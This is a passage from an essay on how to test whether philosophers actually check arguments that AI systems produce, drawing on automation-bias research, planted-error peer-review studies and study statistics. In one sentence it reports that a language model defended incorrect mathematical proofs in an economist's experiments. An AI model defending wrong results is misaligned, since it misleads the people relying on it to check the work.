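A philosopher may also read the argument herself and use the AI system as a second opinion. If the system misses the error and reports that the argument is valid, she may stop looking.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, studied this kind of reliance in 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms and rated them on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

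| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The table doesn't show how they would have done without a suggestion, and their ratings with correct suggestions can't serve as a baseline because those suggestions may have improved them. The radiologists also only had to choose a category, whereas a philosopher has to explain why a step fails, which may make a wrong suggestion harder to accept.

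In a 2025 experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (dangerous bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans, once with AI assistance and once without. In some scans, the AI system had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable 63% of the time without the AI's marks and 23% of the time with them. The rate fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and was 63% in both conditions for very experienced readers.

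The experiment had too few readers to establish that experts are immune to an AI system's mistakes, and Dratsch's experts clearly weren't. The difference may come from the task, the readers, or the kind of mistake. An expert can inspect a spot the system has wrongly marked and dismiss it, but when the system overlooks something, she has no mark to inspect.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study of mistakes of that second kind. When AI suggestions missed cancers, the share of cancers the typical reader detected fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking showed the readers also looked at these images less closely. If philosophers behave similarly, a false assurance from an AI system would not only influence their verdict but also make them check less closely, most of all for errors that AI systems tend to miss, such as omissions.

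### Distinguishing an expert's own check from a delegated one

A promise not to use AI is weak evidence, as the 506 ICML reviewers showed. ICLR instead required reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and held them responsible for what it wrote, but disclosure also depends on honesty. A reviewer's notes are weaker evidence than they used to be, because an AI system can keep a log that could easily pass for a philosopher's notes. The system that Fang and colleagues built, for example, keeps a log of claims to verify, open questions and findings, and revises it while reading.

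The most direct solution is a supervised session, in which philosophers read the text on a computer without access to AI. A correct objection is then very likely to be the philosopher's own. But the session limits how long the text can be, and people may read more carefully when someone is watching, so it is a better measure of what philosophers can find than of what they usually find. If similar philosophers working at home find many more errors, they may have used AI, though they may also have had more time.

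Oral questioning works with longer texts. Soon after receiving a review, an experimenter can ask the philosopher to explain her objection without notes and to describe a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion false. The experimenter can then replace "only" with "any" in the argument and ask whether the objection still applies. A philosopher who copied an objection without understanding it will probably struggle to answer.

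A reviewer who got the objection from an AI system and then worked through it will answer questions about it well. She did check that step, although the system found the error for her. To learn whether she checked anything else, the experimenter should also ask about steps that her review doesn't mention.

To separate finding an error from assessing it, the experimenters can provide an AI system themselves and record how reviewers use it. Each philosopher first submits a verdict without AI, in a supervised session if possible, then gets access to the system and may revise her review. The objection to "only" counts as her own finding if it appears in her first verdict, and as the system's if it appears only after the system has pointed out the error.

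The experimenters can also plant a mistake in the system's report, as Dratsch and colleagues did with their system. For example, the report could raise a plausible but false objection to an intact argument. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with doctors in training, counted a response as automation bias if it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. By the same rule, a philosopher who repeats the false objection has probably relied on the system. Some philosophers might make the same mistake unaided, so a comparison group should review the argument without the system's report.

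Dratsch says in the Radiological Society of North America's article *AI bias may impair accuracy* that people rely less on automated advice when they feel accountable for their own decisions. Philosophers who know that they will have to defend their reviews in person may therefore check more than they otherwise would. That helps if the aim is a reliable verdict, but it makes the test a poorer guide to how they review when they don't expect to defend their work.

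## Should reviewers be told about the planted errors, and how common should these be?

A philosopher who knows that an argument may contain a planted error will probably look harder for errors than usual. If nobody tells her, she will review it as usual, but she won't have agreed to be tested. How common planted errors are also matters, because someone who finds one in every second text will expect to find more.

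### How much should reviewers know?

| What reviewers know | What the test measures | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | How they usually review | They have not consented |
| Some texts they receive this year may be test items | Something close to how they usually review | Those who agree may be unusual, and some may be on their guard |
| This text may contain a planted error | What they can find when they look for it | It reveals little about their habits |

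Knowing about the study seems to have made little difference in the BMJ's 1998 test, where the one group that did not know found about as many errors as the four groups that did. Another BMJ trial that year, which used real submissions, found no apparent difference in review quality between reviewers who knew about the study and those who did not.

Reviewers in the BMJ's later trial of training knew which papers belonged to the study. They apparently did not know that the papers contained deliberate errors, since some who found the original articles assumed that the papers must be good. It is less clear what Baxt's emergency-medicine reviewers knew, so their results may not show how unwarned reviewers behave.

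Researchers call a change in behaviour caused by being studied the Hawthorne effect. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* covers 19 studies designed to look for such effects. Most found some evidence of one, but the studies were too varied to establish how large it is or when it occurs. A warning about planted errors could have a larger effect than the BMJ's announcement of a study, because it also tells reviewers what to look for.

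Asking reviewers for general consent in advance seems best for most purposes, and researchers have used versions of this approach. Okike's team let reviewers opt out of the research before sending some of them the manuscript by two famous surgeons, but did not tell them which manuscript was the test. A university ethics committee approved this. An opt-out is weaker than consent because a reviewer who never reads the notice counts as willing.

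Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, went further and obtained radiologists' informed consent. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service. The radiologists knew about the experiment but not which scans belonged to it. According to WBUR (2011), if they reported cancer in a test scan, the researchers told them immediately so that nobody wasted time trying to reach the patient's doctor. A philosophy journal could ask its referees once a year whether they would accept occasional test papers.

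A full warning is still useful for a comparison group. Suppose philosophers find 30% of planted errors without a warning and similar philosophers find 70% with one. The first group could probably have found more than half of the errors it missed. The experimenters would also have to give the warning to some people reading intact arguments, because it may lead people to see errors that aren't there.

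### Why do people miss rare targets?

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this increase in misses as targets become rarer the *prevalence effect*.

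The main cause seems to be that people want more evidence before they report a target when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers' criterion for reporting one was higher by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity did not clearly change. Smaller experiments tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower, but the direction is very consistent.

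Searchers may also give up sooner. In simple experiments, some misses happen only because people get used to pressing the "absent" button and press it by mistake. A philosopher writing a review is unlikely to make that mistake, but she could easily stop looking for invalid steps after reading 20 papers without one.

Low prevalence affects experts too. Evans's radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers during their normal work, but only 12% when they read all 100 scans in one sitting. Wolfe told WBUR that the 30% was not a measure of how well the hospital's radiologists perform, and *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that the cancers were fairly subtle. Prevalence may not account for the whole difference between the two rates, because the radiologists knew that every scan in the single sitting was part of a test and may have tried harder.

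How often each kind of target appears matters, as well as how often targets appear overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They may also have been less familiar with the rarest items. If something similar happens in philosophy, a referee who often sees ambiguous words but almost never sees a misreported source could be good at finding the first and poor at finding the second.

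### Would half-flawed sets overstate everyday checking?

Experimenters like to make half of their texts flawed because this gives the most precise comparison for a given number of reviews. But it could make reviewers look better at catching errors than they usually are.

Reviewer A from the earlier example faults 80% of flawed arguments and 20% of intact ones when there are equal numbers of each. If her sensitivity stays the same when flaws are rare but her criterion rises from 0 to 0.5, she will fault 63% of the flawed arguments and 9% of the intact ones. The likelihood ratio of her endorsement will fall from 4 to about 2.5. A study with equal numbers would therefore overstate both how many errors she normally catches and how strongly her endorsement normally indicates that an argument is intact.

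We don't know whether philosophers would shift in this way. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every picture whether they were right. Without such feedback, people sorting items sometimes do the opposite and widen a category as its members become rare. For example, when blue dots become rare, people start to call purple dots blue. Philosophy referees seldom learn whether their verdicts were right, so if serious errors became rare, some referees might start treating minor unclarities as serious.

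We also don't know how common philosophers think serious errors are. Leading journals reject most of their submissions, so a referee may already expect a paper to fail. A set in which half the arguments are flawed might seem normal to her. Most of the experiments on rare targets used rates of 2% to 5%, which may be far below the rate of serious errors in submitted papers.

A philosopher who reads only four arguments can't learn much about the proportion of flawed ones, whereas someone who looks at hundreds of pictures can learn how often they contain a target. The philosopher will rely on what she expected beforehand and on anything the experimenters tell her. The experimenters should therefore not tell her the proportion, and should ask her at the end how many flawed arguments she had expected.

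Experimenters need more reviews when flaws are rarer. To get 100 reviews of flawed arguments, they need 200 reviews if half the arguments are flawed, 500 if one in five is, and 2,000 if one in twenty is. A reasonable compromise is to make half the arguments flawed for most reviewers and one in five flawed for a smaller group. If the smaller group's false-alarm rate and hit rate are both clearly lower, that is evidence that the main result overstates how often reviewers detect flaws in everyday reviewing.

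### What can journals learn from airport security?

Many airports regularly test screeners with *threat image projection*, in which the X-ray machine inserts a stored picture of a gun, bomb or other threat into the image of a passenger's bag. The TSA, which screens American airline passengers, explains in *Threat Image Projection* that its officers take these tests daily and that it uses the results to evaluate individual officers and plan their training.

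Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* that screeners get a message when they find an inserted image, when they fail to find one in time, and when they report a threat but the machine has inserted nothing. Screeners therefore learn almost at once which threats were artificial. They also get feedback that their ordinary work can't provide, because real threats are so rare, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* notes.

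These tests are meant to improve screeners as well as measure them. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether inserted targets help people find the rare real ones. In one experiment, students searched pictures for either of two letters. The researchers then mixed in extra pictures that always contained a target, usually the same one of the two letters. Detection of that letter in the ordinary pictures rose from 71% to 79%. Detection of the other letter rose only from 67% to 70%, which could easily be due to chance.

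If a journal's test papers mostly contained mistakes about the scope of "necessarily", its referees might get better at noticing those mistakes and little else. To improve refereeing generally, the journal would need to plant a variety of errors. The referees' later scores would also be a poor measure of how referees elsewhere check arguments, because the testing would have changed these referees.

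The benefits at real airports are less certain. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with those that did not, but they point out that screeners' performance data are classified. CREST's *What improves people’s ability to detect rare targets* warns that inserted images may not look real enough to make threats seem more common.

Planting errors also has drawbacks. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues had tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was to include bursts of pictures with many targets and give feedback on them, and this also increased false alarms. The full title of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan. A journal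 might likewise do better to find a second referee for a real paper than to send the first referee a fake paper.

A screener can deal with an inserted gun in a few seconds, but a referee can spend several hours on a test paper. The 1998 BMJ experiment produced 221 reports. If each report took three hours, the reviewers spent more than 650 hours on a paper that the journal had already accepted. A philosophy journal that already struggles to find referees could run such tests only rarely unless it paid for them.

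### What do covert submissions show?

Some researchers have sent test papers to journals without telling even the editors. In a study published in 1982, the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci chose 12 articles by authors at prestigious American departments, each from a different well-regarded psychology journal. They invented new authors and institutions, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential", and resubmitted each article to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. Only 3 of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed that the article they were handling had already been published. Nine articles went through normal review, and the journals rejected eight of them, often for alleged methodological flaws.

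New reviewers might have rejected many of the articles even under the original names, so the rejections don't establish that the journals were biased against unknown authors. These journals rejected about 80% of all submissions. If each of the nine articles had had an 80% chance of rejection, there would have been a 44% chance of eight or more rejections. Reviewers also disagree a great deal. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel, Barwich and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which two reviewers' ratings of the same manuscript had an average correlation of only 0.34.

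Peters and Ceci would have had to randomly assign prestigious and obscure names to copies of the same articles to isolate the effect of the names. Their result is better evidence that editors and reviewers often fail to recognise published work. The editors and reviewers had not agreed to spend their time on the study, and some of the commentaries that *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed with it objected to the deception.

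The "grievance studies" hoax of 2017–18 caused a larger dispute. James Lindsay, Helen Pluckrose and Peter Boghossian wrote 20 papers that they considered absurd or morally repugnant, and submitted them to journals in fields such as gender studies. When the hoax became public in October 2018, journals had accepted seven of the papers and published four of those. The feminist philosophy journal *Hypatia* had accepted one of the seven. One published paper reported made-up observations of dogs in parks in Portland, Oregon.

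The journals retracted the published papers. Portland State University, where Boghossian taught philosophy, concluded that he had done research on human subjects (the editors and reviewers) without its ethics board's approval, and barred him from such research until he completed training. His defenders saw the hoax as satire or as a way to expose a problem that editors would never have agreed to expose. They are right that the editors could not be told, because editors who knew which papers were fake could not have shown whether they would otherwise accept them. But the hoaxers could have asked a journal's publisher or an academic society for permission without telling the editors.

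Their results are also hard to interpret. They did not submit comparable sincere papers to the same journals, so we don't know whether seven acceptances out of 20 is unusually high. They could also revise papers in response to reviews and send rejected ones elsewhere. If a mediocre paper has a 15% chance of acceptance at each journal, it has a 48% chance of getting into at least one of four.

An acceptance also doesn't show that the reviewers missed a particular error. Reviewers of the dog-park paper had no easy way to find out that the hoaxers had invented the data. In a purely theoretical paper, a reviewer could reasonably endorse an argument written as a joke, because the authors' insincerity is not a flaw in the argument. The hoax is good evidence that some journals will publish papers with ridiculous premises. To show that reviewers in these fields check less carefully than others, the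 hoaxers would have needed versions with known errors, intact versions, and reviewers from several fields randomly assigned to them.

Secret tests can avoid these weaknesses. Okike's reviewers did not know which manuscript was fake either, but the journal knew, an ethics committee had approved the plan, and the study randomly assigned which reviewers saw the authors' names.

### What do experimenters owe reviewers afterwards?

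Once the study is over, the experimenters should tell every reviewer which texts were test items, what the planted errors were, and why they couldn't reveal this earlier. Otherwise a philosopher who accepted the flawed passage about jurors might repeat its argument in her teaching. Reviewers of the intact versions need an explanation too, since they gave their time to a test. If the experimenters debrief some reviewers while others are still working, those reviewers may tell the others about the test, so it is better to keep the review period short and debrief everyone together afterwards. Reviewers should also be able to withdraw their reviews from the study.

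The experimenters should keep individual scores confidential, even from the journal. Airport authorities can require further training for screeners who do badly, but screeners are employees who take many tests. A philosopher who misses one planted error may only have been tired, and she might lose invitations to review on very weak evidence if an editor learned of it. Removing names may not be enough to keep reviewers anonymous, because a particular university may have only one senior specialist in medieval logic. The experimenters should therefore report results only for larger groups.

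False source labels need separate justification. If experimenters attribute a flawed argument to a real philosopher, reviewers may think less of her, so the experimenters need her permission and must tell the reviewers the truth afterwards. Experimenters can often avoid lying, for example by truthfully telling one group that an AI system wrote the argument and telling another group nothing about its source. If a philosopher and an AI system wrote an argument together, the experimenters can mention only the philosopher to one group and only the system to the other. Both labels are true but misleading, so the experimenters should tell the reviewers about the joint authorship afterwards.

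Finally, the experimenters have to keep the flawed texts out of the literature. If they use a published paper, they should get permission from the journal and the corresponding authors before adding errors, as Wong and colleagues did. As a further precaution, Okike's team invented a study of a training programme that surgeons could not immediately introduce at their own hospitals. In philosophy, it is usually safer to write new arguments, and at least one person at the journal should know which texts are part of the test and be able to stop their publication.

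Reviewers may still share a flawed paper that they were given in confidence. The ICML organisers caught hundreds of reviewers giving papers to language models after agreeing not to. After the study, experimenters should therefore publish each flawed version next to its intact version, with the error clearly marked, so that anyone who has a stray copy can find out what is wrong with it.

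## How would a test of philosophers who endorse AI-produced positions be built?

Such a test would combine methods that researchers have mostly tried separately. Medical journals have planted errors in manuscripts, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos varied authors' names, and Meng and colleagues compared AI-written philosophy with professors' answers. Alharbi varied both errors and affiliations in one study, but its reviewers were AI systems. The combined test for philosophers is only a proposal, and a pilot might show that some details need to change.

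Among studies with human readers, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, came closest to such a test. They asked 505 American adults to rate how logical 32 short comments on news articles were, from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as the argument that people should stick to the tradition of fearing snakes because it had saved lives. They randomly assigned each participant to be told that the comments were written by a person, by an AI system, or by one with the other's help, or to be told nothing about the source.

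Comments without a fallacy had an average rating of about 3.8, and the label made little difference. Fallacious comments averaged 2.5 under the AI label and 2.4 with no label, but 3.4 under the human label. The human label narrowed the gap between good and bad reasoning by more than half. The AI label gave much the same result as no label, so the human label seems to have raised people's trust, rather than the AI label lowering it. People who saw one of the two labels that put a person first also finished about three minutes sooner, which fits with their having checked less.

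This is a very large effect for a short label, so it needs replication before anyone relies on its size. Participants spent less than a minute on each comment and did not have to explain their ratings. Philosophers have more practice at finding bad reasoning, and some may trust an AI system more than an unknown colleague. But the study varied the label and the reasoning separately, which a test of philosophers also has to do.

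### Choosing and auditing the arguments

The experimenters first choose 12 theses, such as "Octopuses have moral claims on us." Some should be positions that AI systems have defended and philosophers have endorsed. A philosopher who has already endorsed an argument can't review it afresh, so she should get new arguments for other theses from the AI system that produced it.

For each thesis, an AI system writes an argument of about 800 words, and a philosopher working without AI writes a control of the same length and difficulty. This produces 24 arguments. The experimenters should pay the human authors enough to do their best work; the professors in Meng's study were barely paid. They should also have the system write several arguments for each thesis and pick one at random from those that pass an audit. Picking the most impressive one would test how philosophers respond to the system's best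 work rather than its usual work.

In the audit, philosophers who won't take part in the main test look for flaws that nobody planted. Such a flaw can hide the effect of the planted error, because a reviewer who would reject either version over the flaw doesn't need to find the planted error.

AI systems can help with the audit. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published papers, and people then judged which were real. The sample included only papers with at least one flagged mistake that might be substantive. But the auditors also need to search for mistakes themselves. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) reports an economist's experiments with leading models. The models followed an objection well once somebody had pointed out the flaw, but they did not identify incorrect results on their own, and one defended incorrect proofs. Newer models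 may do better.

If the auditors find a small slip, the experimenters can correct it in every version and record the change. If a correction requires a new premise, the experimenters should discard the argument, because reviewers would otherwise be judging the auditors' reasoning as well as the author's.

### Making four versions of each argument

The experimenters then plant one error in a copy of each argument, and a panel of philosophers confirms that it is an error. The AI-written argument and the human-written control for a thesis should contain the same kind of error, such as a stray "only". Otherwise reviewers might miss more errors in the AI-written arguments because those errors were harder to spot.

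Xi and colleagues told their model to write errors that were core conceptual flaws, fitted the surrounding text, and could be detected from the text alone. All three requirements are useful in philosophy too.

It is hard to make a planted error fit the surrounding text. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used a language model to insert contradictions into papers and had people assess 50 of them. The assessors judged that 34% did not flow coherently from one sentence to the next, although only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. A reviewer might notice such a passage because it reads awkwardly, without following the argument. The experimenters should therefore have other readers rate how smoothly the intact and altered versions read. They can also make a harmless change to the same sentence in the intact version, so that any trace of editing appears in both.

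Finally, the experimenters need each version in both plain and polished wording, which makes four texts per argument and 96 in total. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) provides some precedent for varying the wording of bad arguments. It reports that emotional framing by AI made people worse at detecting fallacies. Each human author has to write both wordings of her own argument. If an AI system polished her prose, the control would no longer be fully human-authored, and the experimenters could not separate the effect of polish from the effect of AI writing.

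### Who reads what?

Each philosopher reads eight arguments, all for different theses, so nobody sees two versions of one argument or both arguments for one thesis. Four are AI-written and four are human-written. One philosopher's set might look like this:

| Thesis | Who wrote it | Source label | Version | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI system | AI system | Flawed | Polished |
| 2 | AI system | AI system | Intact | Plain |
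| 3 | Person | AI system | Flawed | Plain |
| 4 | Person | AI system | Intact | Polished |
| 5 | AI system | Person | Flawed | Plain |
| 6 | AI system | Person | Intact | Polished |
| 7 | Person | Person | Flawed | Polished |
| 8 | Person | Person | Intact | Plain |

A computer assigns the theses to these roles at random and shuffles their order. Across all philosophers, each argument should appear about equally often in each version, with each wording and under each label. Zubeldia and colleagues used a similar rotation for their AI reviewers. Each combination of error type and severity normally appeared once across the three altered copies of a paper.

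Half of these arguments are flawed, and frequent errors may make people more watchful, so a smaller group should get sets with fewer flawed arguments. The experimenters need participants' consent beforehand and should give them a full explanation afterwards, because half of the labels are false. Nahar's participants also learned afterwards that people had written all the comments with AI assistance.

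A pilot should test how philosophers understand the labels. Nahar's participants took "human with AI assistance" to mean a person's ideas that AI had polished, and "AI with human assistance" to mean an AI system's ideas that a person had refined. They were about as lenient towards fallacies under the first label as under the plain human label, but not under the second. Experimenters who want to know whether a system's reputation for careful philosophy sways people have to mention that reputation in the label.

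With enough philosophers, a further group should see no label, so that the experimenters can tell which of the two labels changed the verdicts.

### What do the reviewers report?

Before reading anything, each philosopher gives her opinion of all 12 theses and of some unrelated ones, so that the theses in the test don't stand out. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) similarly measured people's support for a policy before and after they read a message about it. It used policies on which people were expected to have weak opinions. Philosophers often have strong opinions, so it is even more important to know what they thought beforehand.

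After each argument, the philosopher answers these questions:

- Do the stated reasons support the conclusion? (This is her endorsement.)
- Do you agree with the conclusion?
- How confident are you in your answer to the first question?
- What are the argument's most serious weaknesses, and why are they weaknesses?
- Did you use an AI system, and if so, what did it tell you?

After reading the argument, each philosopher writes out its premises from memory, which can reveal that she corrected a planted error without saying so. Some of the philosophers should work in supervised sessions without AI, because reviewers may not report all their AI use.

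Confidence ratings can't replace the test of whether reviewers find the errors. Nahar's participants were about equally confident under every label, although they were much more lenient towards fallacies under some labels than others. The ratings are still useful, for example to show whether philosophers who endorse a flawed argument had doubts about it.

Two people should score the weaknesses each reviewer writes down, without knowing which version the reviewer read. Cooper and colleagues had their raters score criticisms separately, then discuss large disagreements and change a score only for reasons about the argument itself. They also kept the original ratings. In a trial with 52 criticisms, the discussions took seven to eight hours, and three large disagreements remained. The raters largely agreed on the strength of one criticism even though they held opposite views about its conclusion.

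Some of their disagreements concerned vague criticisms that hinted at an obvious good objection without stating it. A philosopher's comment that "the first premise does too much work" would pose the same problem in a planted-error test. The scorers should decide in advance what a reviewer must say to count as having found the error. For the stray "only", they could require the reviewer to say that a being might be able to suffer and still lack moral claims.

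Cooper's raters needed 5 to 15 minutes to rate a criticism of a short text. A philosopher who reads 800 words and writes down her reasons might need 20 or 25 minutes per argument, or about three hours for all eight. The experimenters should let her split this into two sessions and publish their analysis plan before the first session.

### What would each explanation predict?

| Explanation of the endorsements | Intact and flawed versions | Effect of the source label | Effect of polished wording | Written reasons |
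|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers check the reasoning | They endorse flawed versions much less often, under every label and wording | Little or none | Little or none | Many located objections |
| They rely on the source | The gap is narrow under the label they trust | The trusted label raises endorsement, most of all for flawed versions | Little or none | Few located objections under the trusted label |
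| They rely on polish | The gap is narrow for polished texts | Little or none | Polish raises endorsement, most of all for flawed versions | Few located objections to polished texts |
| They endorse conclusions they already accept | The gap is narrow for theses they like | Little or none | Little or none | Objections mostly to theses they dislike |
| They delegate the check to an AI system | The gap depends on which errors the system finds | Little or none | Depends on whether polish sways the system | Objections that some reviewers can't explain when questioned |

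The gap may be close to zero everywhere, as it was for the AI reviewers in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025). Researchers edited each paper to break its reasoning and compared its reviews before and after, and the edits had no statistically significant effect. If philosophers showed no gap either, their endorsements would be no evidence about whether these errors were present. The reason would still be unclear, because the philosophers might have relied on something other than the reasoning or found the errors too hard to detect.

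Real philosophers will probably produce a mixture of these patterns. Suppose the gap between endorsements of intact and flawed versions is 40 points for plain texts under a human label. Polish alone or an AI label alone reduces the gap to 25 points, and the two together reduce it to 10. These reviewers check the reasoning, but polish and source each weaken the check by a similar amount. If polish made no difference under the human label but reduced the gap from 25 to 10 under the AI label, polish would seem to matter only to reviewers who already trusted the source.

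How carefully philosophers check can also depend on the kind of error. They might catch an invalid step whichever label the argument carries, but accept an AI system's account of Ockham without checking it. Averaging the results for both kinds of error would make them look moderately careful about each.

### Why should true and stated authorship vary separately?

If every argument were correctly labeled as AI-written or human-written and philosophers missed more errors under the AI label, the reason might be that they trusted the label or that AI-written prose makes errors harder to see. Hiding the author's identity would help with the first problem but not the second.

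With all four combinations of author and label, the experimenters can measure the label's effect by comparing the same AI-written text under both labels. They can also compare AI-written and human-written arguments under the same label. This second comparison is less reliable because the experimenters can randomly assign a label but not who wrote a text, so the AI-written arguments might differ from their controls in some way that the matching missed.

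Some readers will notice that a label is false. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, human reviewers recognised 72% to 84% of AI-written research proposals, depending on which of three models had written them, so choosing another model may not solve the problem. A philosopher who reads typical AI prose under a human label may conclude that the experimenters are lying and distrust every other label too.

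At the end of the study, the experimenters should ask each philosopher who she thinks wrote each argument, because a reader can remember a label without believing it. In Nahar's study, 415 of the 505 participants correctly identified the label they had seen, and the effect of the label on fallacies remained when the researchers looked only at those 415.

The main analysis should still include the philosophers who doubted the labels. The people who notice an AI system's style may also be the most careful readers. If the experimenters excluded them, the randomly assigned groups might no longer be comparable.

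### A worked result

Suppose 60 philosophers judge eight arguments each. That gives 480 judgements, or 120 for each combination of label and version if we ignore wording and true authorship. These results are invented:

| | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse the intact version | 84 of 120 (70%) | 84 of 120 (70%) |
| Endorse the flawed version | 48 of 120 (40%) | 72 of 120 (60%) |
| Gap | 30 points | 10 points |
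| Likelihood ratio of an endorsement | 1.75 | 1.17 |

If the experimenters had used only intact versions, they would have concluded that the label made no difference. The flawed versions show that the philosophers were much worse at telling good reasoning from bad when the reasoning carried the AI label.

An endorsement is also weaker evidence under the AI label. If an argument has a 50% chance of containing this kind of error, an endorsement raises the probability that it is free of the error to 64% under the human label, but only to 54% under the AI label.

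Greater leniency alone would not explain this result well. If the AI label had only made philosophers more willing to approve arguments, without affecting how well they could tell intact ones from flawed ones, they should have endorsed about 85% of the intact arguments and 60% of the flawed ones, under the same bell-curve assumptions as d′. They endorsed only 70% of the intact arguments.

But the averages don't show how many philosophers stopped checking. All of them could have checked less thoroughly under the AI label, or a third could have checked as well as they did under the human label while the rest endorsed flawed arguments as readily as intact ones. With only two arguments per philosopher in each cell, the experimenters can't tell which happened. They could learn more by reading the philosophers' written reasons or by giving some philosophers many more arguments.

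The two gaps differ by 20 points. To see how much of this could be chance, we first calculate the standard error, which measures how far the result would typically vary if the experimenters repeated the study. If all the judgements were independent, it would be

√[(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 120] ≈ 0.087,

or 8.7 points. The 95% interval is about twice as wide in each direction, so the difference is 20 ± 17 points. The true difference could reasonably be anywhere from 3 to 37 points.

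### What if the judgements are not independent?

The judgements are grouped by philosopher and by argument, because each philosopher makes eight of them and several philosophers judge each argument. Differences in the philosophers' general strictness have little effect on comparisons between the four percentages in the table. Each philosopher reads two arguments in every cell, so a strict one lowers all four percentages by similar amounts.

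The philosophers may also differ in how strongly the label affects them. If the effect has a standard deviation of 20 points between philosophers, that variation adds 20/√60 = 2.6 points of uncertainty and widens the interval only from ±17 to about ±18.

Differences between arguments are a bigger problem because there are fewer arguments than philosophers. The AI label might make philosophers miss an error in a technical argument about knowledge but not one in the argument about octopuses. Suppose the label's effect has a standard deviation of 20 points between arguments, so that about one argument in six shows no effect or the opposite effect. If all 60 philosophers read the same eight arguments, this adds 20/√8 = 7.1 points of uncertainty. The combined standard error is √(8.7² + 7.1²) = 11.2 points, and the interval becomes 20 ± 22, so the study could no longer rule out that the label makes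 no difference to philosophical arguments in general.

With 24 arguments, the interval is about ±19 points, so it would just exclude zero. This is the main reason to write 24 arguments when each philosopher reads only eight. Adding philosophers can't make up for having too few arguments. Under these assumptions, the interval would still be about ±14 points even if a million philosophers read the same eight arguments.

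Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) describe the same problem in clinical psychology, where a researcher who compares two therapies wants a conclusion that holds for other therapists as well as other patients. For similar reasons, *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that researchers who repeat a study use new materials as well as new participants, and often more materials than before. A second team testing philosophers should therefore write its own arguments.

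Statistical models can take both kinds of grouping into account. Nahar and colleagues used one that let average ratings vary between people and between comments. With few arguments, the experimenters should also let the effect of the label vary between arguments, or the interval will be too narrow.

Sixty philosophers are probably too few. If the true difference is 20 points and the judgements are independent, a study of this size would still fail to rule out a difference of zero about 36% of the time. The experimenters would need about 130 philosophers to have an 80% chance of ruling it out with 24 arguments that vary as described.

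More detailed questions, such as whether the label matters more for AI-written than for human-written arguments, require even larger studies. With 60 philosophers, the estimate of that difference would have an interval of about ±34 points even if the judgements were independent. The experimenters should therefore choose one or two main questions in advance and treat the rest as exploratory.

### Are there enough specialists?

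Only a few people may be able to judge a new argument about God's foreknowledge as well as its author can. Cooper and colleagues had six raters for a dataset that covers much of philosophy, and one of them made 946 of the 1,458 ratings. A test that needs 130 specialists in one narrow debate is impossible.

The best remedy is to use arguments that any professional philosopher can assess, and to recruit people from many universities. The experimenters can also invite specialists and report the specialists' results separately. Several teams could use the same protocol with different arguments and combine their results.

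This doesn't show how specialists behave in their own field. They know the usual mistakes, but they may read familiar passages quickly. If a position has convinced five specialists, a study of 130 other philosophers is only indirect evidence about how those five reached their verdict. The surgeons' experiment has a similar limitation. According to Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016), the researchers cautioned that they had studied only one orthopaedic journal and didn't know whether the result would hold elsewhere.

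### Do philosophers behave the same way outside a test?

A philosopher who endorses a position in print has her reputation at stake and may have thought about it for months. In the test, she gets less than half an hour and nothing happens if she is wrong, so her usual checking could be much better than the test suggests. It could also be worse, because a casual endorsement on social media may follow only a quick read, and nobody asks her to list the argument's weaknesses.

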